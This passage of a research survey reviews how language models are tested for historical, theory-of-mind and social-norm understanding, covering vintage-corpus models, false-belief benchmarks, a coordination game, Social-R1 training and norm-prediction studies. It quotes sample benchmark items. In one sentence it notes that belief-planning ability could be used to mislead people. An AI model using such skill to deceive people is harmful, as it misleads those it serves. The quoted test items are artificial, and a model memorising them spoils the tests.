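| TypewriterLM (base) | 1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| Talkie (base) | 1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B (base) | 2025 | 66.2 | 54.0 |

Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, leads talkie by 15 points when the test is in modern wording, but by less than two when it is in older wording. Much of what looks like missing common sense in a vintage model is therefore unfamiliarity with modern writing, and the same is true of modern models reading old prose. Claude's imitation of old prose may be inaccurate in ways that affect the scores, but the result still suggests that no single test should be treated as a pure measure of what a model understands about daily life.

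TypewriterLM's knowledge of history is much more limited. The developers collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines and measured how improbable a description of each was under the model. The descriptions became more improbable for events around the cutoff and stayed so for later ones, while a modern model showed no such rise. They then asked the model about particular events and the years in which they happened. The better of the two chat versions gave the right year and some correct detail for 6.2 per cent of events before the cutoff and 0.1 per cent of those after it. The first figure makes the second less reassuring as evidence that the training data contained no later text, because a model that can report only one in sixteen of the earlier events could have been trained on accounts of many later ones without its answers showing it.

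### Answering as a particular writer would

People in 1876 disagreed with one another as much as people do now, so a model that has learned "the Victorian view" of a subject has learned a caricature. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models with 866 questions that each describe who is answering and when. The questions are based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930.

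In one question, the model has to say how central Thomas Babington Macaulay, a British official who argued for English schooling, was to the rise of Western education in India, answering as Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist historian, would have in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians themselves had introduced Western education before Macaulay's famous memorandum. In an 1882 report, the colonial government credited Macaulay. An answer that credits Macaulay would therefore be authentic to the period but wrong for Basu.

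The first way of scoring the test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the genuine answer than to several wrong ones. On this measure, the training text clearly made a difference. The talkie base model beat its web-trained twin by 39.5 per cent to 18.2 on filling gaps in period texts, by 44.0 to 34.1 on knowledge and inference, and by 24.9 to 13.6 on composing a passage to suit a given context.

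Some of that difference is style, because a modern model assigns low probability to old prose whatever its content. When Underwood and colleagues gave a small modern model extra training on period text, its score on the gaps rose from 8.6 to 36.2 per cent, close to talkie's, but its score on composed passages rose only from 9.5 to 14.9 per cent. Talkie may therefore have learned something about who would have said what, as well as how people wrote, though it had not learned much. Most questions have one genuine answer and three to seven wrong ones, so guessing would score between 12.5 and 25 per cent.

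In the second method, a model writes its own answer, and a Claude model compares it with the genuine answer and the wrong ones. Large modern models score much higher than talkie. On the questions that call for writing in a given voice, the chat version of talkie scored 32.9, GPT-5.4 scored 68.0 and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. The large models are reasoning models, and they were probably trained on far more text than talkie, including much of what later writers said about the nineteenth century. They still exaggerate the period's speech and manners. Characters in their fiction say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and the women are too pious.

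To check whether models use the description of the speaker, the researchers shuffled the descriptions so that GPT-5.4 answered questions as the wrong person. Its score on the writing questions fell from 68.0 to 54.3, so it was evidently using the speaker's social standpoint. But it kept most of its score, so a good part of the test rewards competent writing that would suit many speakers.

Training a model only on old text does not teach it how periods within the past differ. When asked to write for a particular date, Talkie's chat version sounded about 13 years too modern on average, probably because its corpus contains more text from the later decades. The scores for free answers are approximate. When six people judged pairs of answers, two people judging the same pair agreed 67 per cent of the time, and they agreed with the automatic ranking about as often.

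### Predicting the politics of a pandemic

A model can also apply political ideas to an event it has never read about. GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was trained on ordinary web text rather than old books, but that text ended in October 2019, just before COVID-19 appeared. In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) used GPT-3 to test whether American political thought in 2019 already implied which side would support masks and lockdowns.

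The answer was not obvious beforehand. Political psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of threats and contamination, and Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014. From that evidence, one could reasonably have expected conservatives to demand the stricter rules.

The experiment worked as follows:

1. Each prompt began with a political identity, such as "I am a strong conservative and a lifelong Republican", followed by a vote for Trump or Clinton in 2016.
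2. A sentence then explained that a new coronavirus had caused a pandemic and that there was controversy over one of 49 issues, such as whether masks should be mandatory.
3. The prompt ended partway through an opinion, and GPT-3 completed it. With variations in wording there were 358 prompts, and the researchers ran each 500 times, for 179,000 completions.
4. A second program scored whether each completion was closer in meaning to, for example, "good idea" or "bad idea".
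5. A forecast counted as correct if the gap between liberal and conservative completions ran in the same direction as the gap in real surveys.

The direction was right in 84 per cent of cases. The researchers validated the method on 37 questions about older disputes such as abortion and gun control. For 35 of those questions, most wordings gave the right direction.

GPT-3 had plenty of relevant material to draw on, since Americans had argued about compulsory vaccination and government mandates for decades. The prompts also described each issue as a political controversy, and the researchers chose the issues after they knew what people had fought over. The scoring ignores the size of a gap. Even so, the model had to apply existing commitments to the new cases of masks and lockdowns, which takes more than recall. When the researchers prompted it for reasons, the liberal completions tended to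 appeal to public safety and trust in government and science, and the conservative ones to freedom and distrust of government.

GPT-3 wrongly predicted that conservatives would be keener than liberals on requiring proof of vaccination in restaurants and on planes. A crude rule that liberals favour government restrictions would have got this right. GPT-3 also predicted that conservatives would fear the virus more, often because they saw it as a foreign weapon, while some liberal completions expressed calm because scientists and the government would cope. This isn't what happened, though it was plausible given the politics of 2019. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that such wrong predictions may mark points where history departed from its expected course, but accept that they may simply be errors. The suggestion is hard to test, because no result could count against the model if correct predictions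 show that it understood the ideology and wrong ones show that history was surprising.

### What gets into a corpus by mistake

A cutoff date excludes later material only if the documents are dated correctly. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany, and an earlier version could list New Deal laws. Luo and colleagues traced an answer about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to a much later volume of a periodical that libraries catalogue under the year it began. The volume had therefore been treated as pre-1913.

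The problem is worse for languages whose old books carry no publication dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) tried to build a corpus of Chinese texts from before 1840 by dating each book from the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This method placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After rebuilding the corpus, Liu searched it for new signs of late text and still found at least four books apparently from after 1840, as well as thousands of notes by a modern editor. None of the tests run on the finished model had revealed them.

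Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later social values could have entered their model undetected, which is the kind of data leakage that matters most for the study of social concepts. A view of marriage from 1960 is harder to spot than a reference to the United Nations, because somebody might have held the same view in 1910.

Scanning errors have the opposite effect, making a vintage model look less capable than its sources would allow. The software that converts images of old pages into text often produces gibberish from worn type. In a controlled comparison, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on the output of conventional scanning software learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. Newer software reads the pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern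 facts.

### Texts and the people who wrote them

Even a perfectly dated and transcribed corpus would leave most people out. It would include only people who could write, and only work that a publisher accepted, a library kept and a project scanned. TypewriterLM's corpus is heavily American and British because Harvard's library holdings are, and this selection adds to the cultural biases that researchers find in present-day models. Underwood and colleagues sought out books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from cities such as Bombay and Tokyo, but they concede that published writing mostly reflects the experience of elites. They also cite the linguist Thierry Poibeau, who doubts that a model of texts is a model of the minds behind them. Yakura and colleagues likewise call a vintage model a "generative extension" of what people wrote and others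 preserved, and warn against treating it as a sample of what people believed.

In 1930, for example, many clergymen, columnists and judges published opinions about married women with paying jobs. A woman in that position probably published nothing, whether she disagreed with them or agreed and needed the money. A model trained on the published opinions could learn the social norm she was breaking, the reasons people gave for it and the terms in which they would criticise her. That would be real competence with the norm, but it wouldn't show how many women quietly ignored it or how many of their neighbours minded.

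The COVID-19 study gives some reason to think that text can reflect the views of people who are not professional writers, because GPT-3's completions mostly agreed in direction with the answers of ordinary survey respondents. But by 2019 millions of ordinary people were posting their opinions online, so GPT-3's training text represented the population much better than a university library's books do. GPT-3's results are therefore poor evidence that a model trained on those books would reflect the public's views.

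Yakura and colleagues propose a more direct check, in which researchers train a model further on one person's writings up to a certain date and compare its answers with what that person wrote afterwards. This would work for a novelist or a politician who left decades of letters, but not for a woman who left no writings.

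## Tests of reasoning about what other people believe and feel

People work out what others believe, want and feel from what those others have seen, said and done. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind and have long tested it in children with very short stories. Researchers can give a language model the same stories as text.

The best-known test is the false-belief task, which the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In a typical item, Priya finds a paper bag she has never seen before. It is full of popcorn, but the label reads "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. The test-taker must then say what Priya thinks is in the bag.

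The answer is chocolate. A child hearing the story knows that the bag holds popcorn, and gets the question wrong by answering popcorn. Questions about true beliefs are less useful, because anyone can answer them by describing the world and ignoring what Priya believes.

If the bag is instead clear plastic and the rest of the story stays the same, Priya can see the popcorn, so the right answer is "popcorn", whatever the label. A model that keeps track of what Priya can see should change its answer, while one that has only learned that misleading labels in stories go with mistaken characters will still answer "chocolate".

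### The dispute over GPT-3 and GPT-4

Early results were discouraging. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Theory-of-Mind?*, concluded that social intelligence and theory of mind "do not emerge automatically" in large pretrained models. They contrasted this with GPT-3, which could already write stories with emotional arcs very like those in human fiction. Apparently a model could write convincingly about feelings and still do badly on questions about them.

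In February 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported the opposite, in a paper first titled *Theory of mind may have spontaneously emerged in large language models*. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, a research assistant who did not know his hypothesis wrote forty new false-belief tasks, so that no model could have memorised them. The version Kosinski published in 2024 compared eleven models' scores with earlier results from children. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

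One of those three reviewers, Ullman, had been Kosinski's first prominent critic. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), Ullman made small changes to the stories, such as making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5, the predecessor of GPT-4, passed the original items and failed many of the altered ones. Ullman argued that researchers should start out sceptical and give unusual failures more weight than a high average. This is reasonable if the aim is to find out how a model gets its answers. A calculator that added correctly except when a number contained a 7 would have a faulty method, even if its average score were high.

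Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), a second group of critics, found that models which did well on standard test items often failed when the stories changed slightly. Their paper, *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues compared models directly with people and found that GPT-4 performed at or above human level on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection.

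The failures on transparent containers may have had a simpler cause than missing theory of mind. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changed the stories one step at a time to find where models went wrong, and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container recognises what is in it. The paper calls this a gap in common sense. But knowing that people learn about what is in front of them is a large part of theory of mind, so the failures still count partly as failures of theory of mind.

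### Memorised items and newer models

A model may pass these tests from memory, either because it trained on the items themselves, which *Understanding Large Language Models* describes as likely for GPT-4 and older published tests, or because it learned the plot. Kosinski's new stories rule out memorised wording, but a model trained on hundreds of stories about mislabelled boxes could still match a new one to the familiar plot. Altered items like Ullman's help with this problem, because following the familiar plot then leads to the wrong answer.

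This protection weakens once the altered items are public. Ullman's items have been online since 2023, so a newer model that solves them may have trained on them or on discussions of them. Newly generated stories provide better evidence. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, used a program to generate 440 false-belief items about people and objects moving between rooms. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, answered every question correctly on 10 per cent of the items. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model from September 2025, did so on 81 per cent.

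Newer models still do badly on questions that experts write to detect shortcuts. In *Social-R1*, Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026) built ToMBench-Hard, a set of 800 such multiple-choice questions, with changes like Ullman's to what characters can see or know. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 59 per cent on it, compared with 88 per cent on an easier public test. Human experts scored just under 90 per cent on the hard set. The model did worst on questions about intentions, scoring 38 per cent.

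### Choosing the same word as someone else

In a story test, the model only comments on other people's beliefs. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which the model's success depends on what another player believes. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win only if they choose the same word without communicating. They need to find a Schelling point, a choice that each player expects the other to make.

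In one game the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If both know the other's profession, the sensible choice is "stitches", which suits both. In the next version the tailor knows the surgeon's profession, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor, and both know this. The surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring and should pick "scalpel", so the tailor should pick it too. If neither knows anything about the other, the expected answer is "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either job.

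Rocca and colleagues ran ten such scenarios on 14 models, with three versions of each and three ways of wording the instructions, for 1,260 games in all. Google's large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the expected word almost every time when both players knew each other's profession or only one did. When only one player knew, most of the other models succeeded in only 20 to 30 per cent of games, usually because the informed player did not take into account that the other was uninformed. When neither player knew, almost all the models failed unless the instructions told them to think about what the other player knew, and even then most succeeded in only 10 to 30 per cent of games. Gemini 3.1 Pro also did poorly without that instruction. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6 per cent of the time.

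The winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had the advantages of writing the scenarios and grading the models' reasoning. It was also the only large frontier model in the study, so the claim that only frontier models can do the task rests on one example. No people played the game, so nobody knows whether they would find "bicycle" obvious. A tailor who notices "scalpel" on the list might guess that the other player is a surgeon and choose "stitches". If both players reasoned this way, they would win, but with a different word from the expected one.

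### Bringing a belief about

Rocca and colleagues also found many games in which the models correctly worked out what each player knew but still failed to match. Slater and colleagues used a more direct measure of this gap between stating a belief and acting on it. They gave a model a list of goals. In one example, the laptop must end up in reception and Olivia in the cafeteria, while Olivia still thinks the laptop is in the break room.

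The model has to move Olivia and the laptop into the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. If it moves the laptop while she is watching, the plan fails. Harder tasks combine up to three sets of goals, or involve what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Each task also had a matching story with questions about it, so the researchers could compare planning with answering questions. Forty people also did the planning tasks.

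| | All questions right (%) | Planned the false belief (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8 | 79.5 |
| People | not tested | 54.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7 | 47.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9 | 36.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10.0 | 0.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.3 | 0.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best at answering questions but produced only a third of the false beliefs, so judging it by its answers alone would badly overestimate its ability to produce them. GPT-5 did about equally well at both tasks, though often on different items. In 74 cases it successfully planned a belief but failed the matching question, and in 62 it did the reverse. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks in that format.

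GPT-5's lead over people needs some qualification. The people were paid online participants who had passed two practice tasks, and they dragged figures around a screen because a text version had gone badly in a pilot. They may have been bored or confused by the controls. Unlike real colleagues, the simulated characters go wherever the player sends them. Still, a system that can plan who will see what could use that ability to mislead people as well as to inform them. All the models, like the people, were better at producing true beliefs than false ones.

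A smaller version of the same gap appears in story tests. If a shopper in a story picks up a closed carton of broken eggs and walks to the till, a model may correctly answer that she doesn't know the eggs are broken and then predict that she will complain about them. SimpleToM, a benchmark by Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), includes questions about both characters' knowledge and their behaviour. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-5 scored 73.6 per cent on SimpleToM and 99.2 per cent on a version that apparently added the character's mental state to the prompt. The older GPT-4o rose only from 66.6 to 73.6 per cent. GPT-5 could evidently use the information when it was provided, but often did not work it out and apply it unprompted.

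### Models that also take in images

The evidence is much weaker for vision-language models, which process pictures as well as text. In *Belief Without Behavior*, Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026) placed two agents in a virtual room with two boxes, one of which hid a reward. One agent knew which box held the reward and had to help or mislead the other through movement, gaze, facial expression and occasional speech. The researchers ran 200 trials on each model. Telling the informed agent to consider what its partner believed made no reliable difference.

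Most of the eleven vision-language models could not produce signals that pointed consistently in one direction. One of the larger models, InternVL with 14 billion parameters, signaled clearly when it was trying to help, but its partner almost entirely ignored the signals. A hybrid system with a module built to track beliefs succeeded. On a scale from −1 (the partner always went against the signals) to 1 (the partner always followed them), it scored 0.90 when the informed agent competed without trying to deceive, and −0.44 when the agent tried to mislead.

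These results do not establish that vision-language models in general cannot act on beliefs, because Yan and colleagues tested only models with 15 billion parameters or fewer and no commercial systems. They also tested no people. Some of the failures probably came more from trouble with moving and seeing than from trouble reasoning about other minds. In one model, signals became clearer when the researchers removed the pictures.

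### Wider interpersonal skill

*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader set of social skills than keeping track of who saw what, including reading emotions, managing relationships and learning from feedback. Each of the 137 items describes a situation, mostly from Chinese daily life, and offers three responses to rank from best to worst. An answer counts as correct only if the whole order matches the experts' ranking, so guessing would score about 17 per cent.

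Five frontier models from 2026 averaged 75.1 per cent, and 14 Chinese adults averaged 70.4 per cent. The models were especially good at using emotional information, such as working out why someone is upset and how to respond, scoring 95.6 per cent against the adults' 82.7. Both groups did worst on communication, the only one of eleven areas in which the adults clearly led, by 51.8 to 42.8 per cent.

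One communication item asks how to behave at a first meeting. Ten of the 14 people ranked "bowing at 180 degrees" as the worst option, and one described it as implausible. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 never ranked it last in three attempts, and GPT-5.5 explained the bow as a sign of politeness. Models can learn from text that bowing is polite, but writers less often mention that people don't bend in half to greet each other, perhaps because readers already know it.

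The models' higher average does not show that they have better social skills than people. The facts of the popcorn story determine what Priya believes, but in NICE a panel of experts decided which response was best, and ordinary adults disagreed with some part of the experts' ranking on about three items in ten. A model could outscore those adults by being closer to the experts' taste. The communication result is also fragile, because it depends on twelve items spread over six narrower skills. Claude Opus 4.7 got all of the few items on conversations with several turns right, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus got them all wrong. NICE also tests how well models rank replies, which isn't the same as having a conversation.

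### Training a model to reason about people

Most of the models in these tests had gone through post-training, so a high score does not show how much they learned from predicting text. Wu and colleagues' Social-R1 shows the effect of training two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning on just 700 questions from ToMBench-Hard.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would reward only the right answer. Wu and colleagues worried that a model trained this way would look at the options, pick one, and then invent a justification. They therefore also rewarded the reasoning. One score checks whether the model notices social cues first, then interprets them, then considers people's goals, and only then answers. Another checks whether each step fits the story. Roughly, they combined the scores like this:

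reward = format × (right answer + order of steps + content of steps) × length

The weights on the reasoning terms in the brackets increase during training. Because the scores for format and length multiply everything else, a rambling or repetitive answer gets little reward even if it is correct. GPT-4o scored the order of the steps. A smaller model, trained on comparisons based on reference reasoning written by o3, scored their content. The standard for the "human-like" reasoning in the paper's title therefore came partly from OpenAI's models.

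The results for the 8-billion-parameter model were as follows, in per cent.

| Test | What it covers | Before | Right-answer reward only | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMBench-Hard | Questions meant to defeat shortcuts | 39.8 | 50.4 | 62.8 |
| ToMBench | Mixed theory of mind | 61.8 | 68.5 | 68.8 |
| SimpleToM | Knowledge and behaviour | 61.8 | 94.3 | 96.8 |
| MotiveBench | Motives | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
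| Hi-ToM | Beliefs about beliefs | 55.0 | 62.3 | 70.8 |
| EmoBench | Emotions | 59.2 | 69.7 | 70.1 |
| TactfulToM | White lies | 46.6 | 48.6 | 50.8 |
| SocialIQA | Everyday social common sense | 77.3 | 77.7 | 77.5 |

The model improved on tests from other research groups, so it did not simply memorise its 700 training questions. It also seems to have learned to rely less on the answer options, since it mentioned them much less often in the early steps of its reasoning. When the researchers added irrelevant details to 40 stories that both it and the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had solved, the two models remained about equally accurate, and the smaller model's reasoning was much shorter.

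But the gains are too uneven to call this a general social skill. The model improved by 35 points on SimpleToM, by four on white lies and by almost nothing on everyday common sense. Part of the gain on MotiveBench may have come from repairing a weakness in the model's step-by-step reasoning, since the untrained model scored 79.3 per cent with that reasoning switched off. Most of the average improvement came from the simple right-answer reward. Wu and colleagues also claim that their 4-billion-parameter model beats Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on every test, but in their results it scores lower on white lies, with 49.4 per cent against 55.1.

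All eight tests are multiple choice, so they cannot show whether the training would help a model comfort a friend or hide a laptop from someone. Rocca and colleagues doubt that training on fixed stories would teach models to separate their own knowledge from other people's. They recommend training in games where a model can succeed only by taking another player's perspective. Testing Social-R1 on their word game would be an easy way to check whether their doubt is justified.

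It seems unlikely that only 700 multiple-choice questions taught the model from scratch what people want and know. More likely, the model had already learned much of this, mainly from text, and the rewards made it use that knowledge.

### Whether a test for children works on a model

A child who passes the false-belief task can usually also keep a secret, play a trick and explain why her brother is looking in the wrong cupboard. Because these abilities tend to develop together in children, a task that takes a few minutes can stand in for all of them. They need not develop together in a model, which may also have been trained on the psychology papers in which the test appears. Critics therefore object that the task measures something different in a model than in a child, such as familiarity with a kind of story.

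Defenders of the models could accept all this and stop relying on the children's test. No child has been screened with Slater and colleagues' planning tasks, and memorising a plot helps little when a model has to give three people different beliefs about two objects. To succeed, a model has to track separately where the laptop is, where Olivia thinks it is, and sometimes where Liam thinks Olivia thinks it is. If it does this reliably in new cases, it has functional understanding of belief, whether or not it works the way a child does. Studies of the models' internal activations address how it does this.

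This is a good reply for GPT-5 and beliefs, but Slater and colleagues point out that their tasks do not test reasoning about desires or emotions. Reliability is also still in doubt. They set the same tasks in five places, and across the six models the odds of success were about a quarter lower at a wedding reception than in a government building, even though only the names of the rooms and objects differed.

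## Tests of everyday social norms

Few everyday social norms, such as the rule that laughing is fine at a party but not at a funeral, have an official version that researchers could check answers against. Researchers therefore ask a large group of people how appropriate a behaviour is in a given situation, and treat the average rating as the norm. They then ask a model to predict that average. The usual score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's predictions and the real averages. Researchers can also calculate this error for each person's own ratings, and count how many people have a larger error than the model.

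### Why a predictor of averages beats individuals

Suppose three people rate three scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), and a model tries to predict their average ratings.

| | Eating on a bus | Crying at the movies | Singing in the park | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1.33 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1.67 |
| Kim | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1.67 |
| Average of the three | 5 | 6 | 6 | |
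| Model | 6 | 5 | 7 | 1.00 |

The model has the lowest error, although it never matched the average exactly. In every scenario, one of the three people did. The model's error is lowest because its ratings are never far from the average, whereas each person holds an unusual opinion or two. Those opinions count as errors even when there are good reasons for them. For example, Rosa may have given eating on a bus a 3 because she cleans buses for a living.

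The people also had a different task from the model, since they gave their own opinions and it guessed the group's. Rosa may know that most passengers are more relaxed about food than she is, and she might have said 5 if asked to guess the average.

### Models compared with 555 Americans

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, made this comparison with 555 scenarios, which paired 37 behaviours, such as flirting, reading and belching, with 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenarios on the 0-to-9 scale. The researchers later asked each model five times per scenario to estimate the average American rating, and averaged its answers.

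The people could give only whole numbers and the models could use decimals, so the last column, which rounds the models' estimates, is the fairer comparison.

| Model | Mean error | People beaten, with decimals (%) | People beaten, whole numbers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1 | 97.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0 | 96.0 |

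Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, finds this especially impressive because the test is "rigged in favor of humans", since what people typically say defines the right answers. People's average answer is correct by definition, so the test favors them as a group, but it does not favor any one person, as the example of Rosa, Dev and Kim shows.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differed, but argue that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is, so their ratings are also estimates of the consensus. This is plausible for fighting in church but less so for taking a selfie on a date, where many people would probably just say whether it annoys them. A better test would also ask people to predict the average, as the researchers suggest.

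The models' estimates accounted for between 82 and 91 per cent of the variation in average ratings across scenarios, which the averaging effect does not fully explain. A model could not achieve this by always answering near the middle of the scale. Its estimates had to reflect, for example, that people accept a behaviour in the park that they would condemn at a job interview. This is good evidence that the models have learned a great deal about American norms, whether or not they have learned more than Americans have.

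The study by Strimling and colleagues is weaker evidence about where the models learned social norms than about whether they know them. Strimling and colleagues conclude that statistical learning from language alone can produce this knowledge, but the commercial assistants they tested had been through post-training, and some also process images. Häggström adds that the study measured only knowledge of norms, not inclination to follow them.

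### Mistakes the models had in common

The survey respondents rated reading in church 6.43 on average. GPT-4.5 predicted 2.73, and the predictions from Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that respondents thought of hymns and prayers, while the models treated reading as a private activity that might disturb the service. All four models also rated mumbling at the movies two to three points too low, perhaps because they didn't account for mumbling being the considerate way to speak during a film. They rated kissing at the movies 1.5 to 3 points too high, which may be because films and novels often include such kisses but seldom mention their effect on people sitting behind.

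When one model's estimate was too high, the other models' estimates also tended to be too high. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Strimling and colleagues think these shared errors may reflect a limit on what a system can learn about social life from patterns in text.

There are less dramatic explanations for the shared errors. The models probably trained on much of the same text. "Read in church" is also a short description, and a model that pictured someone reading a thriller there might have judged that scene correctly. Some of the overlap must come from the survey, because the researchers measured every model against the same averages, and any quirk in those averages looks like an error that all the models share.

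Other mistakes were specific to one model. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 4.7 points too low, while the other three models were off by 1.13 points or less. Claude Sonnet 4 rated writing at a job interview 3.7 points too low, while the other three rated it 2.4 to 3.1 points too high.

Because models share errors, a second model is a poor check on the first. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports that simple averages became steadily more accurate as groups of people grew, but soon stopped improving as groups of models grew.

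### Ninety societies

The Global Study of Everyday Norms can be used to check whether a model that scores well on American norms also applies them to other societies. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) describes the survey, which covered 150 norms and had 25,422 participants in 90 societies. Each scenario places one of 15 behaviours in one of ten situations, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. Participants answered in a local language on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

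In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, who had all worked on the American study, asked four models to predict the average rating of every scenario in every society. They checked whether the models underestimated the differences between societies and whether they got the pattern of those differences wrong. If the real averages for kissing in a park were −1, 0 and +1 in three countries, predictions of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 would put the countries in the right order but halve the differences, while predictions of +1, 0 and −1 would show the right amount of variation but reverse the order.

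The models made both mistakes.

| Model | Size of differences between societies (% of real size) | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The models were good at telling which scenarios a given society finds more acceptable (last column), but poor at telling which societies are more accepting of a given scenario (second-to-last column). They seem to have learned mostly what societies have in common. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed that GPT-5 understated the differences between societies, then registered a prediction that the other three models would too, so the finding is unlikely to be due to chance. Random noise in the survey averages does not explain the understatement, since correcting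 for it raised the first column only to between 47 and 54 per cent.

Some behaviours were much easier for the models to predict than others. GPT-5's correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. The models did best on behaviours that respondents often called vulgar. One possible reason is that people write about how attitudes to kissing in public differ between countries, but rarely about where it is acceptable to read a newspaper. This explanation is plausible but not established, as the study covered only 15 behaviours.

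Accuracy also varied widely by society. In a typical society, GPT-5 came closer to the local averages than 55 per cent of respondents did, but the figure ranged from 5 to 94 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 did better, with a mean of 82 per cent and a range from 17 to 99. The averaging effect helps a model here, as it did in the American study. Even with that help, GPT-5's predictions of the local consensus in its worst society were further off than almost every respondent's personal opinion. The near-perfect American percentiles do not carry over to the rest of the world, although the two studies also used different scenarios, scales and kinds of participant.

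Errors tended to be smaller in more developed societies. GPT-5's correlation within a society averaged 0.89 in the West (including all of Europe), 0.88 in Latin America, 0.84 in Asia and 0.78 in Africa. Most of the link with development disappeared when Eriksson and colleagues took into account how unusual a society's norms were and how sharply its people distinguished between scenarios. But the second factor is itself closely tied to development, so the study cannot cleanly separate these explanations from others, such as a shortage of African text in the training data. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports another study, on moral values rather than everyday manners, in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other nations.

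When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to those it gave for Australia, with the United States second. But these default ratings were not especially close to what Americans in the survey had said. The models defaulted to their own estimate of American norms, which was not quite accurate.

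The models did little better at estimating how norms had changed. An earlier survey had covered 120 of the same scenarios in 26 of the societies about twenty years before, and Eriksson and colleagues asked the models to estimate ratings for both periods. GPT-5 got the direction of change right for 52 per cent of the scenarios, whereas always answering "more permissive now" would have scored 56 per cent. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat that score, with 65 per cent.

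The survey is an imperfect measure because about 70 per cent of participants were students and the samples did not represent whole nations. Eriksson and colleagues tested whether the high share of students mattered by asking GPT-5 specifically about university students, but its answers hardly became better at capturing the differences. A national average also hides disagreement within the country. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, found that people's judgements within a culture varied enough to reject the idea of one fixed national answer.

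### Asking in the local language

Models may predict Turkish norms, for example, more accurately when prompted in Turkish than in English. Eriksson and colleagues tested this possibility in 16 societies with 30 scenarios each, using the survey's own translations. Prompts in the local language reduced errors slightly, by between 0.02 and 0.11 points on a scale five points wide. The models had understated the differences between societies, and local-language prompts closed between 22 and 69 per cent of that gap.

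Larger differences between a model's answers about different countries are an improvement only if they match real differences. To check whether they do, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. Asking about each country in its own language nearly doubled the variation in Claude Opus 4.6's answers compared with asking in English, but the answers tracked the real differences no better. For two of the four models, the added variation matched the real differences somewhat better.

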